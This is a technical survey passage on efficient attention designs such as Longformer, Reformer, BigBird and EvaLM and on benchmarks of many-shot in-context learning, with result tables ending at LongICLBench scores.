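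Longformer used dilation only in its character-prediction models, which trained on sequences of up to 23,040 characters and processed 32,256 at test time. A small Longformer reached 1.00 bits per character on enwik8, against 1.05 for Reformer. In a short training run on another set of Wikipedia text, widening the window from 32 in the bottom layer to 512 in the top one gave 1.21 bits, against 1.24 for the reverse order. Adding dilation to two heads, which let them attend directly to more distant characters, improved 1.21 only to 1.20.

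For the other tasks, Beltagy and colleagues started from RoBERTa, a version of BERT that Facebook had trained to fill in hidden words. RoBERTa accepted 512 tokens and had a learned vector for each position. The team repeated those 512 vectors eight times to cover 4,096 positions, replaced RoBERTa's attention with the windowed kind and trained the model further on long documents. Its error started at 1.96 bits per character with the copied vectors, compared with 10.3 with random vectors for the new positions and 1.85 for RoBERTa. After 65,000 training steps, the error of the model with copied vectors fell to 1.71.

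They then fine-tuned the model on six tasks. The comparison model was RoBERTa, which read each document in pieces of at most 512 tokens.

| Task | What the model does | RoBERTa | Longformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiHop | Picks an answer using facts from several documents | 72.4 | 75.0 |
| TriviaQA | Finds the answer to a quiz question in Wikipedia text | 74.3 | 75.2 |
| HotpotQA | Answers from two relevant paragraphs among ten | 63.5 | 64.4 |
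| OntoNotes | Links mentions of the same person or thing | 78.4 | 78.6 |
| IMDB | Labels film reviews positive or negative | 95.3 | 95.7 |
| Hyperpartisan | Spots strongly one-sided news articles | 87.4 | 94.8 |

The large gain on Hyperpartisan comes from a dataset of only 645 articles. Gains on the other tasks were modest. For several of them, Beltagy and colleagues attribute this to the data, since most IMDB reviews fit in 512 tokens and the text near the answer in TriviaQA is often enough to answer the question.

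Ablation tests on WikiHop show how much parts of Longformer's design contributed. Cutting the input from 4,096 tokens to 2,048 lowered the score by 0.7 points. Removing the separate weights that Longformer uses for global attention lowered it by 1.6 points, and removing global attention as well lowered it by 8.3 in total. Global attention, which connects the question directly to the evidence, therefore helped far more than doubling the input length.

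A later variant used a Longformer encoder to read scientific papers of up to 16,384 tokens and a decoder with full attention to summarise them. It scored 46.6 for word overlap with the human summaries, compared with 44.4 when it read only the first 4,096 tokens.

### A prompt of 1,000 demonstrations

Suppose a prompt holds 1,000 demonstrations of 25 tokens each, about the length of a TREC question with its label. In full causal attention, each token attends to itself and everything before it, so each head in each layer scores 25,000 × 25,001 / 2 pairs of demonstration tokens, or about 312.5 million. If each token attends to only the previous 512 tokens, the number falls to about 13 million, or 96% fewer.

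The 512-token window covers the latest 20 demonstrations. Information from demonstration 1 has to travel 25,000 tokens to reach the end of the test item, which takes 49 layers at 512 tokens per layer. A 12-layer model could reach back only 6,144 tokens, so demonstrations 1 to 755 could not affect the answer. A model with GPT-3's 96 layers is deep enough in principle, but the content of demonstration 1 would have to be preserved through 48 intermediate steps, and attention mixes it with other text at each one. With a dilation of five, 12 layers would be enough, but each token would directly attend to only about five of the 25 tokens in any earlier demonstration.

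Global attention gives a much shorter route. In a left-to-right language model, a global token at the start of the prompt can't collect information from the demonstrations, because they all come after it. A global token placed after the demonstrations can collect from all of them and pass the result to the test item in the next layer, but it has to represent 1,000 examples in a single vector. It is better to make the test item's own 25 tokens global, as Longformer did with questions. They then attend directly to all 25,000 earlier tokens, which adds 625,000 scores per head and layer, or 5% more than the window alone.

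In Reformer, a token in the test item can attend to a token in demonstration 1 if their vectors fall into the same bucket in at least one round. This suits tasks where the model should find the most similar example, because the hash doesn't depend on distance in the text. With eight rounds and chunks of 128, Reformer computes at most 51 million scores for this prompt, about a sixth as many as full causal attention.

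Reformer would probably handle prompts with a fixed format poorly. If each of 1,000 demonstrations contains the word "Answer", the copies have nearly the same vector, at least in the lower layers, so the hash puts them all in one bucket, although chunks of 128 are meant for buckets of about 64. Reformer sorts each bucket by position in the text and lets a token attend only to its own chunk and the one before, so the "Answer" in the test item would attend to only the latest 128 to 255 copies. Further rounds of hashing would not help, because nearly identical vectors share a bucket in almost every round.

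| Pattern of attention | Scores per head and layer | Route from the test item to demonstration 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Full causal | 312 million | Direct, in one layer |
| 512 tokens back | 13 million | Through 49 layers |
| 512 tokens back, test item global | 13.3 million | Direct, in one layer |
| Reformer, eight rounds | Up to 51 million | Direct if the hashes match |

A theorem in *Big Bird* (Zaheer, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2020) helps show what the third pattern gives up. The task is to find, for every vector in a list of n, the one furthest from it. One layer of full attention can do this, but if the Orthogonal Vectors Hypothesis holds, a model whose layers each score only about n pairs needs nearly n layers. A prompt would be this hard if every demonstration had to find its own partner among the others. When only the test item has to find a partner, n scores for each of its tokens are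 enough, and giving the test item global attention provides them.

### BigBird, Linformer and Performer

BigBird, from Zaheer and colleagues at Google, combines a window and global tokens with a few random connections for each token. At 4,096 tokens it beat Longformer on several question-answering tests, though Beltagy and colleagues pointed out that BigBird's training had used 16 times as much computation as Longformer's.

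Linformer, from Wang and colleagues at Facebook, uses learned matrices to compress the n keys and values to a fixed number, such as 256, so the cost grows linearly with n. In the 25,000-token prompt, each of the 256 compressed key-value pairs would represent about four demonstrations on average. Linformer matched RoBERTa on short texts, but according to *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026), the theory behind it rests on very restrictive assumptions.

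Performer is a form of linear attention that uses random projections to approximate the softmax. In *Rethinking Attention with Performers*, Choromanski, Likhosherstov and colleagues (2020) tested it on proteins, image pixels and text.

### Long Range Arena

By late 2020 each new design came with its own choice of tests, so nobody could tell which was best. Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2020), in *Long Range Arena*, put ten efficient Transformers through the same six tasks, with inputs of 1,000 to 16,000 tokens. The models had to:

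- work out nested lists of operations such as "the maximum of these numbers" (ListOps),
- label film reviews from the raw characters,
- decide whether one scientific paper cites another,
- classify small images from a sequence of pixels,
- decide whether a dashed line joins two points in an image (Pathfinder), and
- do the same with a picture of 16,000 pixels (Path-X).

All the models were small and started from random weights. The table gives results for the designs discussed here, as well as for full attention and a model with only local attention. The average excludes Path-X, where no model did better than guessing. The speed and memory figures are for film reviews of 4,000 characters.

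| Model | ListOps accuracy (%) | Average accuracy (%) | Training steps per second | Memory per chip (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 36.4 | 54.4 | 1.4 | 9.5 |
| Local attention | 15.8 | 46.1 | 7.4 | 1.4 |
| Longformer | 35.6 | 53.5 | not reported | not reported |
| BigBird | 36.1 | 55.0 | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| Reformer | 37.3 | 50.7 | 1.1 | 2.3 |
| Linformer | 35.7 | 51.4 | 7.7 | 1.0 |
| Performer | 18.0 | 51.4 | 8.0 | 1.1 |

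Only BigBird did better than full attention on average, by 0.6 points, and it ran at almost the same speed. Reformer was slower than full attention at every length up to 4,000, and half as fast at 1,000. That is worse than expected from the threshold of 2,048, but Tay and colleagues warned that speeds depend heavily on the hardware and the code. Every design in the table used less than a third of the memory that full attention needed.

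Performer had the highest score on Pathfinder, 77.1% against 71.4% for full attention, but on ListOps, which has ten possible answers, it scored only slightly higher than the local model. Tay and colleagues suggested that designs like it might be less effective on nested data.

The benchmark is weak evidence about language models that learn from prompts. Its models learned each task through training, with no pretraining on ordinary text. Longformer scored 62.9% on film reviews in the benchmark, but 95.7% when it read words and started from RoBERTa's weights. In the citation task, the model had to compress each paper separately, with no attention between the two, whereas a model learning from a prompt can compare a test item directly with the demonstrations. Tay and colleagues also gave every model the same size and depth settings, and acknowledged that tuning each one carefully might change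 the ranking.

### Did long-range models use distant text?

A model that can accept 8,000 tokens may not use them all. Sun, Krishna and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Do Long-Range Language Models Actually Use Long-Range Context?* with Routing Transformer, a left-to-right model with 490 million weights. Like Reformer, it groups tokens by similarity, but it learns the groups in training and uses them only in the top two of its 22 layers. The other layers use local attention, which covers the previous 256 tokens. For comparison, they made a Local Transformer from the same weights by replacing the grouped attention with local attention. That model can draw on about 5,000 tokens.

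Sun and colleagues gave the models passages of different lengths from PG-19, a collection of books from before 1919, and measured how well the models predicted ten tokens near the end. They scored the predictions by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among. Beyond 2,000 tokens, extra text made no visible difference to Routing Transformer overall. The Local Transformer's curve began to flatten at around 1,000 tokens, and the model never used text more than 3,000 tokens back, although it could in theory reach 5,000.

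Routing Transformer kept getting better at predicting words that had last appeared more than 2,000 tokens earlier as the passage grew to 8,000 tokens. It also numbered a chapter correctly from a heading 2,300 tokens back. But shuffling all the words in the most distant 6,000 tokens barely changed its overall perplexity, so it seems to have used information about which words had occurred there and little about their order.

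The experiment closest to in-context learning was a copying test. Sun and colleagues pasted the sequence that the models had to predict into the passage at various distances. Both models predicted the sequence almost perfectly when the copy was within the previous 512 tokens, but they got no benefit from a copy more than 2,000 tokens back. If each demonstration were 25 tokens long, the models would get no benefit from exact wording more than 80 examples back. In another test, the models had to choose the true continuation of a passage from six candidates. Text more than 2,000 tokens back did not help here either, and the two models did equally badly.

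It is unclear how much of this is due to sparse attention, because Sun and colleagues had no full-attention model with an 8,000-token window for comparison. They cite earlier work in which a smaller ordinary Transformer stopped improving after about 1,000 tokens, so the flat overall curve may largely reflect how little a novel's next word depends on distant pages. *Lost in the Middle* (2023) connects their result to a theorem that longer context can bring only a marginal average gain for a broad class of sequences.

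Routing Transformer's copying failure is harder to explain away, because the answer appeared word for word in the input, but it may come as much from the training text as from the attention pattern. The model was trained on books, where exact copying over thousands of tokens is seldom useful. Reformer copied almost perfectly over 512 positions after training on exactly that task.

Other studies support the same conclusion but don't separate the two causes. *Simple Local Attentions Remain Competitive for Long-Context Tasks* (2021) found that overlapping the attention windows, which lets distant tokens interact more, did not improve results on the final tasks. *Lost in the Middle* also cites a 2023 analysis by Qin and colleagues, who found that efficient Transformers relied more on recent text and made poor use of the rest.

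### No demonstrations, and no switch to sparse attention

None of these papers tested a model with worked examples in its prompt. Reformer and Longformer appeared before GPT-3 made in-context learning widely known in May 2020, but the others came later. Longformer, BigBird and Linformer were fine-tuned on their tasks, and the models in Long Range Arena were trained from scratch on each one. Longformer's main models and Linformer were also pretrained to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides, which does not prepare a model to continue a prompt. Most of the models were probably too small to learn much from examples in a prompt. The evidence on in-context learning from this period is therefore indirect. It comes from Reformer's copying task, the benefit of giving questions global attention in WikiHop, and the pasted sequences of Sun and colleagues.

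The largest language models kept full attention or something close to it. GPT-3 used banded attention only in every other layer, so a test item could still attend directly to any demonstration in the remaining layers.

Developers of such models had little to gain from going further at 2,048 tokens. At about that length, Reformer at best matched the speed of full attention, and BigBird ran slower than full attention at 1,000 and 2,000 tokens in Long Range Arena. The quadratic steps were also a tiny share of GPT-3's arithmetic, and recomputing attention scores instead of storing them already saved memory during training.

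Several designs were also poorly suited to models that write from left to right. Linformer's compressed keys mix earlier and later tokens, and Longformer's global tokens attend in both directions. Tay and colleagues chose tasks without text generation partly because not every design could do it. Zaheer and colleagues used BigBird's sparse attention only to read documents and kept full attention for writing summaries, which were about 200 tokens long.

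Sparse attention also had practical drawbacks. Beltagy and colleagues had to write their own GPU code for dilated windows because the standard libraries had no suitable operation. Wang and colleagues described an earlier sparse design that ran 20% faster but performed 2% worse. A developer about to spend millions of dollars on one training run had good reason to avoid that trade-off, especially when longer text seemed to improve predictions very little.

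*Efficient Attention*, a bibliography on Gwern Branwen's website, noted in mid-2023 that full attention remained surprisingly competitive and that none of the many alternatives had replaced it in more than a few niches. It added that changes to the Transformer tended to bring smaller gains than reported, and that hardware optimisation such as FlashAttention had made much longer windows practical. Sparse attention returned to large models in 2025, when developers began training models with it from the start.

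## Early models and prompting methods built to read more examples

Reformer and Longformer select pairs of tokens by similarity or distance for any kind of text. In 2022 and 2023, several research groups instead relied on the fact that each demonstration in a prompt usually makes sense without the others, so a model might read them separately. Reading them separately removes most of the quadratic work, because nearly all of it compares tokens in different demonstrations. It also avoids the length limit set by a fixed number of position vectors, because every group of demonstrations can use the same ones.

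### Reading groups of demonstrations separately

Structured prompting, from Hao and colleagues at Microsoft, and parallel context windows, from Ratner and colleagues at AI21 Labs, both appeared in December 2022. Neither needs any further training of the model. They share the same basic procedure:

1. The software divides the demonstrations into groups, each short enough for the model's normal window.
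2. The model processes each group alone, with position numbers that start afresh, and stores the keys and values.
3. The test item takes the positions that follow a full group, so every group seems to come directly before it.
4. The tokens of the test item attend to the stored keys and values of all the groups at once.

Full causal attention over 24,000 tokens of demonstrations computes about 288 million scores per head and layer. Splitting the demonstrations into twelve groups of 2,000 tokens, with attention only within each group, reduces this to about 24 million. A 25-token test item that attends to all the groups adds 0.6 million. In general, using M equal groups cuts the work of encoding the demonstrations to about 1/M.

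The reused positions probably mattered more than this saving at the prompt lengths of the time. In a model of GPT-3's width, full attention over five windows (10,240 tokens) would take only about 7% as many multiplications as the rest of the network.

The two methods differ in whether they adjust the softmax. Suppose that with one group of demonstrations, a test token gives half its attention to the test item and half to the group. With five such groups, the test item's share falls to a sixth. Hao and colleagues therefore multiply the exponentials of the test item's scores by M, the number of groups, which brings the share back to a half. They found that the model otherwise gave the test item too little attention, and that a factor of exactly M worked best. *Focused Large Language Models are Stable Many-Shot Learners* later attributed falling accuracy in ordinary many-shot prompts to the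 same loss of attention to the query. Ratner and colleagues got large gains without any rescaling, perhaps because they mostly used three windows, while 1,000 TREC examples take about nine windows.

### Where the gains appeared and where they faded

Hao and colleagues report that, on text classification, their method scored three to five points higher than a normal prompt filled with as many examples as would fit. Their 13-billion-parameter model scored 81.4% on TREC with 116 examples in one window and 85.1% with 1,000 in groups. Results also depended less on which examples the researchers drew. When the smallest model classified sentences as subjective or objective, the standard deviation of its accuracy fell from 6.8 points to 0.8.

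Extra examples helped less on other kinds of task. On HellaSwag, the 13-billion-weight model rose from 71.9% with 24 examples to 72.1% with 200. On Natural Questions, where the model answers real search queries from memory, the middle-sized model fell from 14.0% with 100 examples to 13.7% with 1,000. This makes sense if demonstrations mainly convey the format and the possible answers, since a thousand unrelated questions do not contain the answer to the next one.

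The gains also shrank in the largest model. BLOOM, with 176 billion weights, averaged 70.9% over ten tasks with half a window of demonstrations, 75.9% with a full window, 76.9% with three windows and 77.4% with five. Filling the second half of one window added 5.0 points, and four more windows added only 1.5. Part of the reason may be that each new demonstration adds less information. But reading the examples in separate groups also lowered accuracy, since Hao and colleagues found that the same number of examples generally worked better in fewer, longer groups.

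Ratner and colleagues tested nine models on 15 classification datasets, and the gain from three windows depended strongly on the number of classes. The table shows some of their results for the largest LLaMA model, which has 65 billion weights. DBPedia is a set of Wikipedia entries sorted by topic.

| Dataset | Classes | Accuracy, one window (%) | Accuracy, three windows (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 2 | 94.1 | 93.8 |
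| AG News | 4 | 84.1 | 84.3 |
| TREC | 6 | 88.1 | 89.2 |
| DBPedia | 14 | 88.0 | 96.0 |
| BANKING77 | 77 | 54.5 | 67.8 |
| Clinic-150 | 150 | 71.8 | 78.9 |

TREC labels the same questions with both 6 broad classes and 50 narrow ones, which allows a comparison of class counts without the other differences between datasets. On AI21's own Jurassic-1 models, three windows added an average of 2.6 points with the broad labels and 8.1 with the narrow ones.

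Missing labels probably explain much of this. At 28 tokens per message, a 2,048-token window holds about 73 BANKING77 demonstrations. If these are drawn at random from 77 equally common categories, about 61% of the categories appear at least once. Three windows hold 219 demonstrations and cover about 94% of the categories. With two classes, a single window holds dozens of examples of each label.

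The position of a demonstration also matters. Models tend to favour labels near the end of a prompt, and parallel windows give a prompt several ends. When Ratner and colleagues ran a small GPT-2 model on AG News, parallel windows placed an example with the correct label closer to the test item in 62% of cases. The gain was about 19 points in those cases, compared with roughly 10 overall.

More windows did not help indefinitely. Returns diminished at around five to seven windows, and extra windows lowered accuracy on SST-2.

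### Parallel windows compared with a simple vote

Neither team could compare its method with full attention over the same large set of examples, because the prompts were too long for their models to read normally. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2023) found two ways to make a fairer comparison in *Revisiting Parallel Context Windows*.

A simple alternative to parallel context windows runs the model once per window, with the test item after each, and takes a weighted sum of the scores for each label. The test item therefore never attends to more than one window at a time. On 11 datasets and two models, the results were within 0.3 points of parallel context windows in 19 of 22 comparisons. The benefit on classification therefore seems to come from having more examples, with little or nothing added by letting the test item attend to all of them together.

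The other comparison used examples that fit in a single window. Yang and colleagues wrote 18 demonstrations for HotpotQA, each with step-by-step reasoning, and had the models answer 500 questions without supporting documents. The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model answered 20.3% correctly with all 18 demonstrations in one window, 19.5% with them split into two windows, and 18.3% with three. The differences are small, but accuracy fell with each added window for both models tested, whether they were given 6, 12 or 18 demonstrations.

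The method failed when each window held only one example. LLaMA scored 18.6% with three examples in one window and 0.7% with three windows of one example each. Hao and colleagues had similarly found that groups of one example worked on their 1.3-billion-parameter model but failed on their 13-billion-parameter one. They suspected that larger models depend more on reading examples in sequence. A window with a single example doesn't show one example following another, which is the pattern the model has to continue.

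Ratner and colleagues had already found that reading documents separately makes some questions harder. They gave Jurassic-1 ten documents per HotpotQA question, either in one window or spread over five. Using five windows raised the 17-billion-parameter model's score from 20.9% to 28.7% on questions that compare two things, such as which of two basketball players had played for more teams. On questions where one document supplies the name to look up in another, the score fell from 27.1% to 24.0%. The test used documents rather than demonstrations, but a task could have the same structure if its rule only becomes clear from considering several examples together.

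### SAICL

Cai and colleagues at Princeton changed the attention pattern and then trained the model to use it. Their method, SAICL (Structured Attention for In-Context Learning), starts from a version of Google's T5 with 770 million weights. T5 has an encoder, which reads the prompt with attention in both directions, and a decoder, which writes the output.

In SAICL's encoder, a token in a demonstration attends to its own demonstration and to the test item, while test tokens attend to the whole input. One layer therefore brings information from all the demonstrations into the test item, and the next layer can pass it back to each demonstration. With parallel context windows, information doesn't pass from the test item back to the demonstrations.

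The pattern also means that shuffling the demonstrations leaves the output unchanged. T5 marks order only by adding to each attention score a number that depends on the distance between the two tokens, and SAICL does this only within each demonstration. In earlier work that Cai and colleagues cite, some orderings reduced the accuracy of ordinary models to near chance. Parallel windows only reduce the variation, lowering the average standard deviation between sets of examples from 3.9 points to 2.6 for the largest Jurassic-1 model.

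If k demonstrations and a test item each have L tokens, full attention in both directions computes (k + 1)²L² scores per head and layer, while SAICL computes (3k + 1)L². SAICL therefore computes about 1/22 as many scores for 64 demonstrations and 1/43 as many for 128, but the measured speed-ups were only 3.4 times and 6.3 times. The feed-forward layers do the same work in both designs, and Cai and colleagues also point to overhead in their code.

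SAICL gives up some of the benefit of caching because its demonstrations attend to the test item, so their stored keys and values go out of date whenever the test item changes. In their experiments, Cai and colleagues had the encoder read a candidate label instead of the test text, and used the decoder to measure how probable that label made the text. They could then store one encoding per label and reuse it for each test text. This takes little computation for two labels, but 150 labels would require encoding all the demonstrations 150 times.

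Cai and colleagues trained each model on one set of tasks, using prompts laid out like in-context learning, and tested it on others. They compared SAICL with a T5 model that had the same kind of training but kept full attention, which is the closest any project of the period came to a controlled comparison. SAICL scored higher in 4 of 14 comparisons with 16 demonstrations and in 9 of 14 with 64. On average, it was 0.4 points behind with 16 demonstrations and 0.7 points ahead with 64.

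It did worst when the training tasks included no classification and the test tasks were all classification, trailing full attention by 2.6 to 5.6 points in all four comparisons. The 28 comparisons are not independent, because half of them use a subset of the tasks in the other half.

Cai and colleagues also compared SAICL with Fusion-in-Decoder, which encodes each demonstration separately with the test item and combines them only in the decoder. SAICL outperformed it in 18 of 28 comparisons, most clearly on classification. The return path through the test item therefore seems to help somewhat.

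Full attention ran out of GPU memory beyond 64 demonstrations, so Cai and colleagues could scale up only the designs that used less memory. SAICL kept improving with hundreds of demonstrations, but the gains levelled off quickly once the number of demonstrations passed the number used in training. Its best result, 60.8%, came from splitting 512 demonstrations into eight groups and averaging their predictions. With the same averaging, full attention reached 59.4% using 64 demonstrations, so SAICL scored 1.4 points higher with eight times as many.

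### How EvaLM reads a long prompt

In 2023, Li and colleagues trained a new language model, EvaLM, from scratch, which was the most computationally demanding approach. EvaLM uses EVA, an attention method that Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2023) derived from Performer in *Efficient Attention via Control Variates*. They showed that Performer's approximation amounts to using one correction for the entire text, and that a separate correction for each token would restore exact softmax attention but require the full quadratic computation. EVA keeps separate corrections for the tokens most likely to matter, such as nearby ones, and uses one shared correction for each group of the others.

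EvaLM splits the prompt into chunks and processes them from left to right. Each token attends exactly to the earlier tokens in its own chunk, but sees all earlier chunks only as summaries. The model creates these summaries by compressing each chunk's keys and values into a smaller set once the chunk is full.

Summarizing chunks reduces the computation but leaves it quadratic, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, because the number of summaries grows with the prompt. If a chunk of 256 tokens shrinks to 8 summaries, each token has 1/32 as many distant items to score, but doubling the prompt length still quadruples the total. The chunk would hold about 13 short TREC questions, so the test item would have only 8 summaries for 13 demonstrations and could not single out one demonstration exactly.

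Three further changes let EvaLM take in many examples:

- **Circular positions.** The model has M learned position vectors and starts again from the beginning when they run out, so token M + 5 has the same vector as token 5. It can therefore read past its training length, though the vectors alone no longer distinguish two demonstrations exactly M tokens apart.
- **Incremental encoding.** The software reads the demonstrations piece by piece and keeps only the summaries and the current chunk. It reuses them for every test question, like a compressed KV cache. On one 80 GB GPU, EvaLM could read 256,000 tokens this way, 32 times its training length.
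- **Many-shot instruction tuning.** After the main training, Li and colleagues trained EvaLM further on FLAN, Google's collection of tasks phrased as instructions. They joined worked examples until they filled 8,192 tokens, where earlier work had used at most 32 examples. For a smaller model with 350 million weights, they also tried 16,384 tokens.

### EvaLM's results

Li and colleagues compared EvaLM with OPT models of the same size on ten datasets, trying up to 2,000 demonstrations. Wherever the test answers were available, they used separate validation questions to choose the number of demonstrations for each dataset. The table gives the averages for the models with 1.3 billion weights.

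| Model | Instruction tuning | Average accuracy (%) | Average prompt length at the best score (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | None | 55.3 | 665 |
| OPT | Many-shot, 2,048 tokens | 54.8 | 1,810 |
| EvaLM | None | 57.0 | 7,337 |
| EvaLM | One-shot | 56.9 | 8,141 |
| EvaLM | Many-shot, 8,192 tokens | 59.4 | 12,558 |

EvaLM with many-shot tuning did best with an average of 269 demonstrations, while OPT did best with 14. EvaLM scored 4.1 points higher but used about 19 times as many examples.

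The average of 269 overstates how many examples EvaLM could use. It includes 1,280 examples for MNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy there was 33.9%, about what guessing among three answers would give, so the "best" number of examples is probably noise. The median over the ten datasets is 160, and EvaLM did best with only 16 examples on three of them.

Reading many demonstrations also explains little of the largest gain, which was on SST-2. On that task, tuned EvaLM scored 84.2% and OPT 73.0%, but EvaLM already scored 82.3%, nine points above OPT, before tuning and with no demonstrations.

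Choosing better examples helped the small models far more than adding random ones. On five of the datasets, Li and colleagues selected the training examples most similar to each test question. This raised the 350-million-weight OPT's average from 43.7% with random examples to 66.0%. The best EvaLM of that size rose from 50.5% to 67.3%, so its lead over OPT shrank from 6.8 points to 1.3. Selecting examples for each question also loses the saving from reusing stored demonstrations.

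The effect of length on accuracy was clearest on TREC. With similar examples, the small EvaLM with no tuning or one-shot tuning reached its best accuracy within 128 demonstrations (about 2,000 tokens), then declined quickly. After tuning on 16,384 tokens, it kept improving up to 768 demonstrations (about 15,000 tokens). Its accuracy fell sharply past 20,000 tokens, although it could process inputs more than ten times that long.

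### Attention or training?

EvaLM's lead over OPT does not show that its attention learns better from examples, because the models differ in several other ways. EvaLM trained on sequences of 8,192 tokens and OPT on sequences of 2,048, and the two models handle positions differently. Li and colleagues also built their own training corpus of 121 billion tokens from the Pile, a public text collection, after removing near-duplicates and noisy documents. Training EvaLM took about 27% less computation than training OPT, partly because of its attention and partly because of the smaller corpus.

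Separating these causes would require a model with full attention, trained on the same text at the same length. Li and colleagues did not train one, although it would have been practical at this size. In a model of width 2,048, scoring and blending take as many multiplications as the rest of the model at about 24,600 tokens. They take a third as many at 8,192 tokens and a twelfth as many at 2,048 tokens. Training with full attention on the longer sequences would therefore have taken about 23% more multiplications per token than on the shorter ones, and by then FlashAttention had removed the need to store the scores.

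Comparisons between versions of EvaLM suggest that training affects how many examples a model can use. The versions tested on TREC had the same attention, but the best number of demonstrations rose from 128 or fewer to 768 when the tuning sequences became longer, and performance peaked near the tuning length. Similarly, the version of SAICL that Cai and colleagues trained on 64 demonstrations did better than the one trained on 16 whenever the test prompt held 16 or more. OPT gained nothing from many-shot tuning, but its sequences stopped at 2,048 tokens, so this result is weak evidence about what a full-attention model could learn from longer ones.

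*MachineLearningLM* (2025) gives later evidence that training matters. Its method continues training an existing language model on millions of synthetic prediction tasks, each with up to 1,024 demonstrations, rather than introducing a new form of attention. Accuracy on new tasks then rose steadily from 8 demonstrations to 1,024, and with hundreds of demonstrations the model matched random forests, a standard method for predicting from tables of data. Standard machine-learning problems like these favour many examples because the rule is often new to the model and each further example helps identify it.

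## Benchmarks of accuracy as examples are added

By 2024 many pretrained models had windows of 32,000 tokens or more, so researchers could test hundreds of demonstrations in one ordinary prompt, without a special attention pattern. Five groups published tests that year, measuring accuracy at each length as they added examples. Their models are now several generations old, so the scores are a poor guide to what a model of late 2026 can do. The tests are still the main evidence on which kinds of task gain from more examples, and on how much of a large window a model can use.

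### From 10 demonstrations to 1,000

Bertsch and colleagues tested five models with about seven billion weights each, including versions of Llama 2 with windows of 4,000, 32,000 and 80,000 tokens, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. They used five classification datasets with 6 to 151 classes and the chat summarization dataset SAMSum. For each number of demonstrations, they drew examples from ten random shuffles of the training set and averaged the results on 250 test questions. They restricted classification output to valid labels so that formatting errors would not lower accuracy.

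Going from 10 to 1,000 demonstrations raised the accuracy of Llama 2 with an 80,000-token context window by an average of 36.8 points over the five classification datasets. Accuracy kept rising or levelled off on nearly every dataset and never dropped significantly.

The gain from adding examples looks large when the baseline is 10 examples, because missing labels lower the first score, as they did in the tests of parallel context windows. Ten examples can show at most 10 of the 151 intents in Clinic-150, while a thousand random ones would show almost every intent if all were equally common.

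Bertsch and colleagues then compared random demonstrations with ones retrieved separately for each test question. Their main retriever was BM25, which ranks texts by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. The table shows the best accuracy that two versions of Llama 2 reached with each kind of demonstration.

| Dataset | Classes | 4,000-token window, random (%) | 80,000-token window, random (%) | 4,000-token window, retrieved (%) | 80,000-token window, retrieved (%) |
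|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 6 | 82.3 | 90.0 | 90.8 | 94.3 |
| TREC, narrow labels | 50 | 61.4 | 77.2 | 78.8 | 83.9 |
| NLU | 68 | 76.9 | 87.5 | 90.0 | 89.6 |
| BANKING77 | 77 | 56.4 | 88.1 | 93.2 | 94.0 |
| Clinic-150 | 151 | 60.9 | 89.3 | 87.6 | 93.8 |

Adding thousands of examples helps much less when a model already has a few dozen relevant ones. With random examples, the longer window added between 8 and 32 points. With retrieved examples it added at most 6, and on NLU it added nothing. On four of the five datasets, the shorter window with retrieved examples did at least as well as the longer window with random ones, though the two TREC differences were only two and four test questions.

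The advantage of retrieval shrinks as prompts grow. On BANKING77, retrieved examples beat random ones by 51.5 points with one demonstration and by 4.9 points with 1,500. On TREC the gap was 1.8 points with 2,000 demonstrations. However, only a fixed set of examples can reuse the KV cache across questions. In a model shaped like Llama-3.1-8B, reading a fresh prompt of 4,000 retrieved tokens takes about 30 trillion multiplications per question. A cached prompt of 80,000 tokens takes about 1,400 trillion to read once, then less than 1 trillion per question. A user who can accept slightly lower accuracy and has room for a cache of about 10 GB therefore saves computation with the long prompt after about 48 questions.

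Careful selection can also improve a fixed set of demonstrations. Zhang and colleagues used a small model to train a few artificial prompt tokens on each task and recorded the direction in which each training example pushed them. They picked the set of demonstrations whose average push was closest to that of the whole training set. With 4 to 128 demonstrations on nine datasets, these sets beat random ones by about 4% on average on Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, and by about 2% on five commercial models.

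### Comparison with fine-tuning

Anyone with 1,000 labelled examples could also fine-tune a model on them. Bertsch and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B both by adjusting all its weights and by using LoRA. With relatively few examples, in-context learning generally did better than LoRA. On most datasets LoRA never caught up, even when trained on more examples than the prompt could hold.

Full fine-tuning usually gave the highest accuracy, but only with far more examples than the prompt could hold. It did worst on tasks with many labels, probably because each label had few training examples. On Clinic-150, neither kind of fine-tuning beat in-context learning with the same number of examples.

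Bertsch and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on 4,096 examples may still be better than prompting with 1,000 when running costs matter most, because a fine-tuned model takes less computation per question. Many-shot prompting seems to suit datasets that are too large for a small context window but too small for good fine-tuning.

The gains were smaller in stronger models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, given 50 to 3,000 demonstrations from Clinic-150, improved, then levelled off quite early. The team did not restrict these models to valid labels, and at least part of their improvement came from giving fewer invalid ones. On summarization, the 7-billion-parameter models kept improving up to at least 250 examples, but only slightly. The best scores on a measure of similarity to the human summaries ranged only from 79.8 to 82.0 across all five models.

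### LongICLBench and scores of zero

LongICLBench gave a much bleaker picture. Li and colleagues, a different team from the one that built EvaLM, chose six tasks with 28 to 174 possible labels. Besides BANKING77 and Discovery, the tasks were:

- sorting Reddit comments by emotion (GoEmotions),
- naming the relation between two things mentioned in a sentence (TacRED),
- naming relations between people and things in dialogue from the television series *Friends* (DialogRE), and
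- finding and classifying names in a paragraph (Few-NERD).

Fifteen models received one to five demonstrations per label and were tested on 500 items per task. The table shows accuracy on BANKING77 as the prompt grows, along with each model's best score on Discovery at any length.

| Model | BANKING77, 2,000 tokens (%) | 4,000 tokens (%) | 7,000 tokens (%) | 14,000 tokens (%) | Discovery, best (%) |
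|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 73.5 | 80.5 | 82.0 | 84.4 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 28.8 | 79.4 | 82.2 | 70.4 | 14.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60.0 | 62.6 | 62.2 | 26.0 | 1.2 |
| Llama-2-7B, 32,000-token window | 30.2 | 70.4 | 72.0 | 77.2 | 0 |
| RWKV | 8.6 | 21.2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Mamba | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

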